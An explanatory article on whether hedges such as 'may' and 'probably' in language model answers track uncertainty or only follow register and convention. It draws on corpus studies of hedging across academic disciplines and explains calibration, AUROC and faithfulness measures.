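# Hedging in language model outputs: a sign of uncertainty or a convention of style

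## What hedges are and how their link to uncertainty can be tested

A hedge is a word or phrase that withholds full commitment to a claim, such as "may", "perhaps", "likely" or "I think". A booster, such as "clearly" or "definitely", strengthens that commitment. People use both in scientific papers, medical advice and ordinary conversation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them too.

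When a model writes that a symptom is "probably due to inflammation", the word "probably" may signal uncertainty about this claim, because the evidence is thin or the model has no firm answer. It may also be there only because similar sentences in the model's training data usually contain such a word, in which case it gives no reason to doubt this sentence more than any other. Checking only the hedged sentences is therefore a waste of effort if hedges are just a habit of style.

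### Hedges and boosters

The term "hedge" is about fifty years old, and at first it had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1972), in *Hedges*, a paper for the Chicago Linguistic Society, was concerned with categories that have vague boundaries. The journal version, Lakoff (1973), also titled *Hedges*, defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff's main example is "sort of". "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true, or close to true, but the same statement is false of a robin, which is clearly a bird, and of a cow, which clearly isn't. Lakoff measured truth on a scale from 0 to 1 and described hedges by how they change a statement's value on it. "Sort of" raises low and middling values and lowers high ones towards zero. His list of hedges also includes "very", "really" and "technically", which few people would now read as signs of uncertainty.

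Two examples near the end of the paper come closer to the modern use. The first is "I suppose that Harry is coming", which Lakoff, crediting the linguist Robin Lakoff, describes as a hedged assertion. In the second, a sergeant who tells a private "You might want to close that window" is in essence giving an order, and the "might" expresses no doubt. Politeness theory explains such cases by people's wish not to be imposed upon. Even without that theory, the example shows that we can't tell from the word alone why the speaker chose it.

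The applied linguist Ken Hyland shifted attention from the category to the writer. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) defines a hedge as an expression that indicates either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a desire not to express that commitment categorically. A hedge therefore need not express doubt. If one biologist doubts that certain genes contribute to a mechanism and another is convinced of it but expects a hostile referee, both are hedging when they write that the genes "may contribute". Firm wording is no better as evidence of conviction, since a sociologist whom Hyland interviewed said he cultivates a strong, committed voice in print "even when I'm uncertain". The definition thus leaves open how closely hedges are linked to doubt, even for human writers, and Hyland warns that one often cannot attribute a given hedge to a single motive.

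*Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) treats boosters in parallel with hedges, giving "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate" as examples. Boosters express certainty and build solidarity with readers who already agree. Hyland's *Disciplines and Discourses* sets real sentences containing hedges and boosters side by side. A biology article proposes that water in a plant's vessels "may flow in advance of ice formation and could refill" some of them, while a sociologist writes that "we must definitely stop following Hegel's intuitions".

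Researchers who study language models have borrowed the term without agreeing on what it covers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes hedging language as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly", so its definition again covers some words that express vagueness, as Lakoff's did. The instructions for extracting hedges in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) include "perhaps" and "I could be mistaken", but also "is what comes to mind" and even "I know for a fact", which in Hyland's terms is a booster. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short fixed list ("might", "could", "may", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and a few more) and ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it.

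*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth scheme, in which human raters graded each answer. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedged, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle grade together with plain statements. An answer that says "likely" is therefore hedged according to the word list but not according to the raters. Even with written definitions, the judgement was hard at first. The two raters' agreement on these grades had a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 1.0 only after they reread the definitions and graded the answers again. Hedge rates from different papers are hard to compare without checking what each paper counted.

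### Register

Register is the way of writing that is usual for a kind of text, field, audience or language. A recipe, a court judgment and a message to a friend differ in register even when they cover the same subject. Biber (2012) points out that the frequency of most linguistic features varies along a continuous range, and that major reference works have tended to overlook how much of this variation depends on register. Comparisons of hedging should therefore use rates, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that kind of text.

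Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in three disciplines and found that hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. His counts also differed widely between disciplines. Textbooks mostly set out claims that a field has accepted, whereas articles put forward new claims that experts may reject. In his examples, the biology textbook explains without hedging how a cell makes a protein, while the biology article includes the phrase "it therefore seems likely that these genes may contribute" to a mechanism. Articles and textbooks differ in both register and evidence, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to each.

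The same difficulty applies to models. A model that had learned only the hedging habits of each register would reproduce the threefold gap. Its hedges would look well placed because they would be more common on new claims than on old ones, even though the model had not estimated how strong the evidence for any particular claim is.

### Three things a hedge might track

"Uncertainty" is itself ambiguous, and hedges could be tracking any of three different things.

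Evidential uncertainty is how far the available evidence leaves a claim open, whatever the writer believes. It differs from the model's internal confidence, which is how strongly the model favours its answer. Researchers estimate internal confidence from token probabilities (the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text), from repeated sampling (asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree) or from internal activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs). Both differ from correctness, which is whether the answer is right.

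Evidential uncertainty, low internal confidence and error often occur together, because models often give inconsistent and wrong answers to questions that experts find hard. But each can also occur without the others. Suppose that two groups of archaeologists disagree about the date of an ancient eruption, with respectable evidence on each side, and that a model gives the earlier date in all 50 samples. Evidential uncertainty and internal confidence are then both high. Nobody can yet say whether the answer is correct, although a test may score it against an answer key that contains one of the two dates. The model should hedge if the purpose of a hedge is to report the state of the evidence, but a flat statement is accurate if the purpose is to report the model's own inclination.

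In the reverse case, an archive records the birth year of a minor official and no historian disputes it, but the model gives five different years in ten attempts. A user happens to see an attempt that gives the right year. A hedge on that answer would fit the model's internal confidence, but not the correctness of the answer or the agreement among historians.

It matters to readers whether hedges track a model's errors or its internal uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares the two in an AI partner's turns. In one condition, the experimenters hedged exactly the turns they knew were wrong. Participants' acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In the other condition, hedges followed a measure of the model's own uncertainty, and only 69% of the flagged turns were wrong. Acceptance fell from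 57% to 41% on the flagged turns that were wrong and from 87% to 49% on those that were correct. The differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so their sizes deserve little weight. Still, a hedge that accurately reflects internal uncertainty will sometimes fall on a correct answer and lead the reader to reject it.

Practical limits often determine which target a study can use. Sadi and colleagues ran their five models through an online service that returned no token probabilities, so they compared the wording with correctness alone. A weak link between hedging and correctness does not rule out a close match between a model's hedges and its internal confidence, because that confidence may itself be a poor guide to the truth.

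### What each reading predicts

An experimenter can test whether hedges track uncertainty or register by changing one and holding the other constant. Suppose a model is asked to summarise a drug trial in the style of a journal abstract, using two prompts that differ only in whether the trial has 40 patients or 4,000. If hedges track uncertainty, the summary of the smaller trial should contain more of them. If they only follow register, both summaries should contain about the same number, since both are abstracts. In a second test, the trial has 4,000 patients in both prompts, but one prompt asks for an abstract and the other for a leaflet for patients. The number of hedges should differ if they follow register, but not if they track only uncertainty, because the evidence is the same.

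Both effects can be present at once, with register setting the usual rate of hedging and uncertainty raising or lowering it. Suppose a model hedges 50% of its claims in abstracts about large trials and 70% in abstracts about small ones, but only 10% and 20% in leaflets about the same trials. It hedges more when the evidence is weaker in both kinds of text, but an abstract about a large trial still contains more hedges than a leaflet about a small one. A reader could therefore learn something about the evidence by comparing hedges across abstracts, but one who took each "may" at face value when comparing that abstract with that leaflet would wrongly conclude that the small trial gave stronger evidence.

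A test that compares how much a model hedges about a stronger and a weaker trial can mislead if the description of the weaker trial itself contains "may" and "appears to". A model that merely copies the tone of its source will then seem to respond to the evidence. The two descriptions have to differ in the facts given, such as the number of patients, but use equally confident wording.

Sadi and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind. They gave five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form with the thing it refers to removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both forms read like short quiz questions and came with the same instruction, but the incomplete form lacked information that the answer depends on. The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered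 the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Hedging rose only modestly when questions were incomplete. Wrong answers contained a hedge 22.3% of the time for complete questions and 27.3% for incomplete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Among correct answers, the share rose from 8.2% to 16.4%. Combining right and wrong answers gives hedging rates of about 14% for complete questions and 22% for incomplete ones. The uncertainty reading predicts an increase, but the two groups of answers do not cover the same questions, because the models had already asked for clarification on many of the incomplete ones. They may have responded to missing information mostly through those requests rather than by hedging.

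### Calibration, AUROC and faithfulness

Three measures recur in this research, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" are right. When a model expresses confidence in words instead of numbers, someone must first decide how much confidence a word like "probably" conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a lexicon that gives each hedging phrase a curve over the range from 0 to 1. The curve shows how much confidence the phrase conveys and how widely impressions of it vary. Those impressions came from a group of language models, so human readers' impressions might produce different curves.

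A signal can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but because the label is always the same, it doesn't help a reader find the errors.

AUROC measures the sorting. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) Draw one wrong answer and one correct answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks the wrong one as more doubtful, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. If the signal is just the presence or absence of a hedge, most pairs tie, and the calculation becomes short. Let w be the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge, and c the share of correct answers that do. The hedge picks out the wrong answer with probability w(1 − c). A tie occurs when both answers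 contain a hedge or neither does, with probability wc + (1 − w)(1 − c), and half of that counts. The sum simplifies to:

AUROC = 0.5 + (w − c)/2

In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones contained a hedge. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.57; the paper reports 0.56 for its three-grade scale. That is a weak signal, but the AUROC could not have reached 1, because the models hedged only about 200 of their roughly 1,170 answers and some 520 answers were wrong. If every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer, w would have been about 0.39 and c zero, for an AUROC of about 0.69. A model that seldom hedges cannot score high on this measure, however well it places its hedges.

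AUROC does not measure whether the stated confidence level is accurate. A model that attaches "99% sure" to all its correct answers and "95% sure" to all its wrong ones scores a perfect 1, even though anyone who took the 95% literally would be badly misled.

Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence that the wording conveys and the model's internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The formulas for it differ in detail. A model that gives the same false answer every time and states it flatly is faithful. The model with five birth years for one official is unfaithful when it states any of them flatly, including the right one. Using words consistently seems to matter more than which words are used. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), the researchers trained a model to attach a particular phrase to each level of internal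 confidence. When they swapped the whole set of phrases for another that ran from "highly improbable" to "definite", the faithfulness score went from 0.78 to 0.80.

### How pooling two fields can mislead

Error rates and hedging habits both vary between fields, so hedges can be linked to errors even when no hedge carries any information about the answer it appears in. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two fields, and it hedges more often and is wrong more often in field A than in field B. Across all 200 answers, the hedged ones will be wrong more often than the unhedged ones, even if hedging is unrelated to errors within each field.

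| | Answers | Answers with a hedge | Wrong among those with a hedge | Wrong among those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 100 | 60 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Field B | 100 | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both together | 200 | 80 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |

Within field A, hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong, and the same is true within field B, so the AUROC in each field is exactly 0.5. When the fields are combined, 35% of hedged answers are wrong, compared with 26.7% of unhedged ones. Hedges appear in 28 of the 60 wrong answers (46.7%) and 52 of the 140 correct ones (37.1%), so the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.55.

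The pooled figure is correct, but readers nearly always know which field they have asked about, so they learn nothing from the hedge. A reader who didn't know the field would learn a little, because a hedge makes it more likely that the answer came from field A, which is the riskier one.

Pooling fields can also hide a real link between hedging and error. Suppose the model hedges 20 of 100 answers in field C, and 12 of those 20 are wrong (60%), compared with 32 of the other 80 (40%). In field D it hedges 60 of 100, and 12 of those 60 are wrong (20%), compared with 4 of the other 40 (10%). When the fields are pooled, 24 of the 80 hedged answers and 36 of the 120 unhedged answers are wrong. Both error rates are 30%, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the pooled test shows no link, even though hedged answers are wrong more often in each field.

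The remedy is to compare answers within a field, or better still within a question. The 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues report is about what the empty hedges of fields A and B would produce, and their questions do vary in difficulty by subject, with the models getting 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones. But they also fitted a statistical model that gives each question and each language model its own baseline rate of hedging. In that model, the odds of a hedge were still about 2.45 times as high on wrong answers as on correct ones (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). Differences between fields are therefore unlikely to explain all of the link they found.

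## How often academic writers hedge, by discipline

Human writers also hedge more in some fields than in others. Linguists have counted hedges in research articles for decades and have found that philosophers use about twice as many per thousand words as physicists. This may be because philosophers' claims are more open to doubt, or because philosophers and physicists have learned to write differently. The counts help narrow down the explanation but aren't enough to establish it.

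### Hyland's count of 56 articles

Hyland counted hedges in 56 research articles, seven from each of eight disciplines, totaling about 330,000 words. The most frequent were "may", "would" and "possible". The articles averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words. Hedges are nearly as common as passive verbs, one of the best-known features of academic prose, which occur about 18.5 times per 1,000 words.

| Discipline | Hedges per article | Hedges per 1,000 words |
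|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 136.3 | 20.0 |
| Philosophy | 137.3 | 18.5 |
| Applied linguistics | 114.3 | 18.0 |
| Biology | 78.9 | 13.6 |
| Sociology | 96.3 | 13.3 |
| Mechanical engineering | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| Physics | 36.0 | 9.6 |
| Electrical engineering | 45.6 | 8.2 |
| All eight | 85.5 | 14.6 |

Philosophy has almost four times as many hedges per article as physics, but only about 1.9 times as many per word, because its articles are roughly twice as long (about 7,400 words compared with 3,750, estimated by dividing hedges per article by hedges per word). Sociology has many more hedges per article than biology, but slightly fewer per word. Hyland also reports that over 70% of all the hedges came from the four humanities and social science fields, but those fields supplied about 59% of the words.

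Rates per word are the better basis for comparison, but they can understate how often authors hedge their claims. An engineer who spends half an article describing apparatus will have a low rate even if every conclusion contains a hedge. With seven articles per discipline, one unusually cautious author can also shift a field's average, so the gap between biology and sociology means little. The average across disciplines is steadier. Hyland found 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words in a larger collection of 240 articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, which was two and a half times the rate for boosters.

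### How researchers count hedges

To count hedges, researchers use a program to find every occurrence of the words on a list, then read each one in its sentence and discard those that aren't hedges. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, searched for more than 200 hedges and boosters. They counted "could" as a hedge in the statement that research outcomes "could also be a result of" time spent on video production, where it expresses a possibility, but not in a sentence about a model that "could not predict" how particles cluster, where it refers to ability. They also counted "our results suggest", but not "suggest" when it only means that someone put forward an opinion. The two researchers coded the texts independently and agreed closely (kappa = 0.95).

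Reading each sentence removes false matches, but it can't recover hedges missing from the search list, and researchers disagree about which words belong on it. Takimoto (2015), in *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles*, followed Hyland's design with 56 articles from eight disciplines, replacing biology with chemistry, and found 23.9 hedges per 1,000 words, over 60% more than Hyland found. Takimoto's broader list includes "proposition", as well as "consider" and "theory", which are both among its ten most frequent hedges. A native speaker of English checked every case, but a philosopher who writes "proposition" or "theory" is often just naming the subject of the article. This may partly explain why philosophy has 40.4 hedges per 1,000 words in this count, far more than marketing at 26.0. Electrical engineering is again last, at 13.8.

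In Takimoto's figures, hedges are still more frequent in the four humanities and social science fields than in the four natural science and engineering fields, but the gaps differ from those in Hyland's table. Hedges are about 1.9 times as frequent in linguistics as in physics in Hyland's table, and 1.1 times as frequent in Takimoto's. Hyland's own figures also vary between studies. His separate study of 26 articles in cell and molecular biology found more than 20 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 for biology in the table.

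The choice of which words to count can also favour one side, because fields prefer different hedges. Takimoto found "think" 128 times in the humanities articles and five times in the natural science ones, whereas "indicate" occurred 14 times in the humanities and 122 times in natural science. A list with "think" but without "indicate" would exaggerate the gap. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra, in *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, compared four "hard" fields (mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering) with four "soft" ones (business, history, linguistics and political science). They counted "can", "could", "may" and "might" together, including uses that express ability or permission and so aren't hedges. The totals were almost the same, at 538 per 100,000 words in the hard fields and 555 in the soft ones, although physicists used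 these verbs about twice as often as historians. But adverbs of likelihood, such as "perhaps" and "probably", were more than twice as common in the soft fields. A claim that one field hedges twice as much as another therefore holds only for the list of words counted.

### Evidence, audience and convention

Hyland offers several explanations for the differences between disciplines, and only some of them are about evidence. Researchers in the soft fields often study people, so they control fewer variables and their results vary more, which gives them real reason for doubt. They also have fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim. This is partly a matter of evidence, since the same data allow more than one interpretation, but writers also have to persuade their readers without a shared test to point to.

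Other explanations concern only the audience. Physicists tend to write for specialists who know the earlier work and accept the same methods, so they can take much for granted. Readers in the soft fields have more varied backgrounds. A marketing researcher told Hyland about writing for people in business as well as academics, and an applied linguist mentioned bringing in psychology and sociology that linguists may not know.

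Scientists and engineers also use few hedges by convention, as one way of keeping themselves out of the text. For the same reason, they prefer "the data suggest" to "we suspect". A mechanical engineer described these impersonal formulas to Hyland as "just conventional ways of expressing inference".

Two of these explanations don't apply to philosophy. Hyland excludes philosophy when describing the mixed readerships of the soft fields, and philosophers seldom have experimental variables to control. They still hedge almost as much as marketing researchers, so the more likely reasons are the lack of agreed grounds and convention.

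Hu and Cao (2015) examined articles in applied linguistics, education and psychology and compared research paradigms, which are broad approaches such as quantitative and qualitative research. According to Yang and Guo, the use of hedges and boosters differed significantly both between paradigms and between disciplines. Disciplinary convention alone can't explain this, because researchers in the same discipline would then use hedges and boosters alike, whatever their paradigm. The kind of evidence alone can't explain it either, because disciplines would then differ little within the same paradigm. Hu and Cao looked only at the sections after the methods, so long descriptions of procedure cannot account for the differences.

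The paradigm is an imperfect stand-in for evidence, because quantitative and qualitative researchers have different teachers and read different journals as well as having different data. Hu and Cao's own explanation of the disciplinary differences also isn't mainly about the strength of evidence. According to Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, Hu and Cao draw on a theory that separates fields where a claim's authority comes from established procedures, as in many natural sciences, from fields where it depends more on the person making the claim, as in the humanities.

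The best evidence that hedging is a convention comes from comparing languages within one field. Yang and Guo cite Mur-Dueñas (2021), who found significantly more hedges in English articles on business management than in Spanish ones. There is no obvious reason for business research to be less certain in English. A difference in writing customs seems a more likely explanation, though English-language journals may attract more ambitious claims.

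Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra found that such conventions are strong enough to identify a group of fields. They sorted their eight disciplines by the frequency of five grammatical and lexical features, including adverbs of stance and clauses that depend on nouns like "possibility". This separated the hard fields from the soft ones without error, using no information about what any sentence claimed. The five features did not include the overall frequency of hedges, which the statistical selection had dropped as unnecessary.

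### Articles, textbooks and other genres

Comparing genres within a discipline removes some of these difficulties. Hyland found that hedges are almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same three disciplines, so differences between disciplines can't explain the gap. For example, a marketing textbook states flatly that "consumers reflect their culture", while a marketing article on a similar subject uses two hedges, "it is likely that" and "in part", when it says that differences in upbringing and experience shape how people shop.

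But textbooks are written for students, and their claims are also older than those in articles. Separating the effects of readership and age requires studying other genres.

| | Mostly new claims | Mostly older claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | Research articles | Review articles |
| Other readers | Popular science | Textbooks |

If writers hedge mainly because a claim is new, popular science should contain many hedges and review articles few. If they hedge mainly because their readers are experts, the reverse should hold. Hyland cites Salager-Meyer's (1994) finding that medical reviews and editorials contain more hedges than research papers, which supports the explanation based on readers. But reviewers often have to reconcile studies that disagree, which is a good reason for doubt even when the studies are old. The evidence on popular science is mixed. Hyland cites Fahnestock's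 (1986) view that it contains few hedges, whereas Takimoto describes a study by Grabe and Kaplan (1997) that found little difference in hedging between popular and professional science writing.

Hedging varies within a single text, and the audience can't explain that variation because the readers are the same throughout. Textbook authors hedge when they speculate about the future, generalise or describe ideas that scientists have abandoned. Hyland quotes a biology textbook in which "it was argued" that simple fungi "could be developed" quickly, followed by "we now know". In medical research papers, Salager-Meyer found the most hedges in the discussion section, where authors interpret their results, and the fewest in the methods section, where they report what they did. These differences are consistent with writers hedging more when a claim is less settled, although writers could also learn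 to use "may" in discussions as a convention.

Other comparisons point towards convention. Chen and colleagues cite Horn (2001), who found that scientists often leave out the hedge when they paraphrase a hedged claim from someone else's paper. Both texts have expert readers, and repeating a claim doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. The usual order of the disciplines can also reverse in talks, although a physics result is no less certain in a talk than in an article. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra report a study by Hyland and Zou (2021) of doctoral students' presentations, in which markers of stance, mostly hedges and boosters, were more frequent in the hard sciences than in the social sciences.

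Newer claims and a different audience therefore probably both contribute to the threefold gap between articles and textbooks, but none of these studies measured how much each matters.

### The same result in an abstract and a discussion

An article often states its main result several times, based on the same evidence. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used this repetition to compare how strongly abstracts, discussions and conclusions claimed the main result in eight journals from the publisher MDPI. GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI, read the full articles and rated the strength of the claim in each section from 1 to 10. The final samples ranged from 193 articles in the humanities journal to 2,955 in the healthcare journal.

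In six of the eight journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings. Authors in the other fields thus appear to state the same result more firmly in the abstract than in the discussion. This would be expected if wording depends on a section's purpose, since an abstract is short and has to attract readers.

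No person checked the ratings. Thelwall considered this unnecessary because the study was about how a language model would interpret the text, but a check matters if the ratings are used to measure how firmly papers are worded. The model may have rated discussions lower because they usually list a study's limitations, even where the result was worded just as firmly. The same model also rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the more mathematical fields. This agrees with the older counts, but, as Thelwall points out, the model may have based its ratings on the topic rather than the wording.

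### Change since 1960

Yang and Guo compared articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics, with 20 articles for each field and year. Between 1960 and 2020, hedges per 10,000 words fell by 38.8% in education, 36.5% in history, 38.3% in mechanical engineering and 40.2% in physics. All the articles predate ChatGPT, so chatbots had no part in the decline. The decline suggests that hedging depends on more than the nature of a discipline's evidence, because otherwise its frequency should change slowly.

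In mechanical engineering and physics, hedging fell by about a third between 1960 and 1990, and the later decline was small enough to be due to chance. In education and history, most of the decline came after 1990. The proportions of different types of hedge hardly changed. Words such as "may" and "suggest", which mark a claim as plausible rather than certain, made up 59% of all hedges in both 1960 and 2020. But within that group, modal verbs became less common, while "suggest", "assume" and "indicate" became slightly more common.

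Better evidence could explain some of this. Physicists measure more precisely than they did in 1960, so they may have less need to hedge. But evidence is unlikely to have improved by a similar amount in four fields with methods as different as those of physics and history. If firmer evidence were the reason, boosters should also have held steady or increased. They did hold roughly steady in physics and mechanical engineering, but between 1990 and 2020 they fell by about a quarter in both education and history. Writers in those two fields seem to say less about how certain they are. Yang and Guo attribute the trend to a more impersonal, data-based style, but acknowledge that they interviewed no authors to confirm this.

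The articles also became much longer over these 60 years, so the number of hedges per article did not fall as much as the rate per word. A 2020 article may contain at least as many hedges as an earlier one.

Other researchers disagree about the hard fields. Hyland and Jiang compared articles from 1965 to 2015 in applied linguistics, sociology, biology and electrical engineering. Yang and Guo report that Hyland and Jiang also found a decline in hedging in the soft fields, but an increase in biology and electrical engineering. But Poole and colleagues (2019), whom Yang and Guo also cite, found a decline between 1972 and 2017 in biochemistry, a field close to biology. Thelwall cites a larger count by Yao and colleagues (2023), who found a decline across 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* from 1997 to 2021.

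The studies may disagree because they differ in their choice of fields, journals and word lists. Yang and Guo, for example, count superlatives such as "highest" as boosters, and boosters outnumber hedges in their sample of physics articles from 1990 onwards. In Takimoto's sample of physics articles, hedges are more than twice as common as boosters. The decline in the soft fields is better supported, because two studies of different disciplines, Yang and Guo's and Hyland and Jiang's, both report it.

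### Words for disagreement

None of these counts includes a separate measure of how unsettled a field is. Chen and colleagues tried a rough measure by searching a large database from the publisher Elsevier, across 24 subject areas, for articles that contained at least one of the words "conflicting", "contradictory", "inconsistent", "discrepant" or "irreconcilable". Psychology had the highest share, at 32%, followed by business and management at 28% and the social sciences at 26%. The share was 9% in engineering, 6% in physics and astronomy, and 4% in chemistry.

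This order resembles Hyland's, with business-related research near the top and physics and engineering near the bottom. Fields that hedge more may therefore also have more open disagreements. Philosophy fits less well because its articles are among the most hedged, but the arts and humanities as a whole reach only 18%, slightly below medicine.

The measure counts an article once if any of the words appears anywhere in it, so longer articles are more likely to be counted, and Hyland's figures suggest that articles in the soft fields are longer. No one checked how the words were used, either. A psychologist who writes about "conflicting goals" may be describing a participant's state of mind, not a dispute between researchers.

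Chen and colleagues also compared sentences, which comes closer to testing whether writers hedge when they are in doubt. They looked for common hedges in 35,572 sentences from medical abstracts that contained signs of conflicting findings and 35,527 that did not.

| Word | Share of sentences with signs of conflict | Share of sentences without |
|---|---|---|
| may | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| suggest | 4.1% | 2.4% |
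| might | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| could | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| would | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| appear | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| probably | 0.4% | 0.7% |

"May" and "might" were about twice as common in sentences that mentioned conflicting findings as in the comparison sentences, but "appear" and "probably" were about half as common. If all hedges reflected doubt, all four words should have been more common in the first set. The two sets may also differ in other ways. The first came from about 34,000 records on viruses, with roughly one sentence from each, and the second from fewer than 6,000 articles, with about six from each. A sentence that mentions a conflict also isn't necessarily an uncertain claim, since the author may be reporting that a new study has resolved it.

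No study here measures how uncertain each claim was. Hedge counts measure only how firmly authors word their claims, which Thelwall calls linguistic certainty. Suppose 60% of the claims in philosophy articles are open, compared with 30% in physics articles, and writers in both fields hedge half of their open claims and none of their settled ones. Philosophers then hedge 30% of their claims and physicists 15%. These same rates would result if both fields had the same share of open claims, but philosophers hedged 30% of all their claims and physicists 15% out of habit. A hedge would then indicate only the author's field, not whether the claim was open. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to judge the evidence for each claim without seeing how the author worded it, then check which claims were hedged.

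## Whether human hedges inform or are polite

Counting hedges in journal articles doesn't show why a particular author wrote "may". Linguists have proposed motives by reading hedges in context, and psychologists have asked speakers and listeners what a word like "possibly" was for. A few researchers have also compared professionals' cautious wording with what turned out to be true.

### A claim as an imposition

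Politeness theory starts from "face", the self-image that people present to others and want others to uphold. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) distinguishes positive face, the wish to be valued and approved of, which criticism threatens, from negative face, the wish to act without interference, which orders threaten. Speakers soften such acts, more so when the listener is powerful or a stranger, or when they are asking a lot. "I think you may have added this up wrongly" protects the listener's positive face even if the speaker has checked the sum twice.

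Myers (1989), in *The pragmatics of politeness in scientific articles*, extended politeness theory from conversation to articles by molecular geneticists. A published article has no single addressee, so Myers assumed an audience of both scientists in general and other researchers in the field. Dudley-Evans (1994), in *Academic text*, quotes Myers's explanation of how a new claim imposes on both groups. A scientist who makes a claim asks the scientific community for credit that only the community can give, and restricts what other researchers in the field can do. If one laboratory publishes the structure of a protein, a second laboratory that has spent three years on the same protein can no longer present it as a discovery. Most claims also deny or replace someone else's. A hedge softens the imposition by presenting the claim as provisional until other researchers accept it.

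One of Myers's examples is the 1953 article in which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the structure of DNA. It begins "We wish to suggest a structure", which Myers reads as softening a claim that pushes earlier proposals aside. Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, questions this reading, because Watson and Crick had already been telling people that they had discovered the secret of life. They were hardly in doubt, so "suggest" did not express uncertainty, but Varttala thinks it may have reflected the traditional modesty of scientific prose rather than deference to rivals. Varttala also cites the rhetoric scholar Charles Bazerman's view that mild wording can even be bold, since scientists who expect nature to prove them right don't need to insist.

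Politeness theory explains some things that convention alone does not. Dudley-Evans accepts that scientists learn to write cautiously as they join a field, but points out that this doesn't explain where the convention came from or why the same scientists sometimes make a claim or criticism without hedging. Myers could explain these cases as impositions that the writer chose not to soften. He also found that writers use different politeness devices in popular science, where they have a different relationship with their readers.

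Hyland rejected the politeness model in a 1998 book on research articles. According to Varttala, he objected that it treats an article like a conversation in which one person might offend another, whereas a scientist who overclaims breaks the rules of a whole community and may lose standing in it. Varttala adds that hedges often placate no one, since members of a rival school will attack a paper however gentle its wording. Varttala also suggests that acclaimed scientists need politeness less than newcomers do. If so, newcomers should hedge more when the evidence is equally strong, but Varttala offers this as a hypothesis and reports no counts of hedges by seniority.

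On either Myers's or Hyland's account, writers may hedge a claim they fully believe, so the dispute between them matters less than it may seem for deciding how far to trust a claim.

### Precision, self-protection and respect

In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland describes three functions of hedges, all of which are supposed to help a claim gain acceptance.

The first reason writers hedge is precision. A biologist who writes that bending "may cause a redistribution" of the threads of a fungus is accurately describing an effect that is plausible but unproven. The second is self-protection. A business researcher writes that "it appears that sponsorship may generate higher levels of awareness". The impersonal "it appears" puts some distance between the researcher and the claim, which limits the damage to the researcher if later work overturns it. The third is respect for the reader.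 A philosopher writes "I believe that the incentives argument for inequality represents a distorted application" of a principle. By writing "I believe", the philosopher presents this as one position among others and leaves readers to make up their own minds.

Only hedges used for precision are directly about the evidence. Self-protective hedges are indirectly informative, because authors have more to fear when their evidence is weak. But they also depend on how much a mistake would harm the author, so someone with more to lose may hedge strong data as much as another author hedges weak data. Authors can also hedge out of respect without having any doubt.

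It is hard to tell which function a hedge serves in a given sentence. The "may" in the sponsorship example could equally illustrate precision, because the effect isn't established. Grammar is one clue, since Hyland associates impersonal subjects ("the data suggest") with self-protection, and "I" and "we" with respect. But the engineer who told him that impersonal formulas are "just conventional" would use them whether or not he felt exposed. A group of expert readers helped Hyland analyse hedges in biology articles for his 1998 book, but Varttala notes that some cases still couldn't be settled. Hyland therefore treats the functions as matters of degree. Dudley-Evans likewise sees no conflict between explaining hedges by caution and by politeness.

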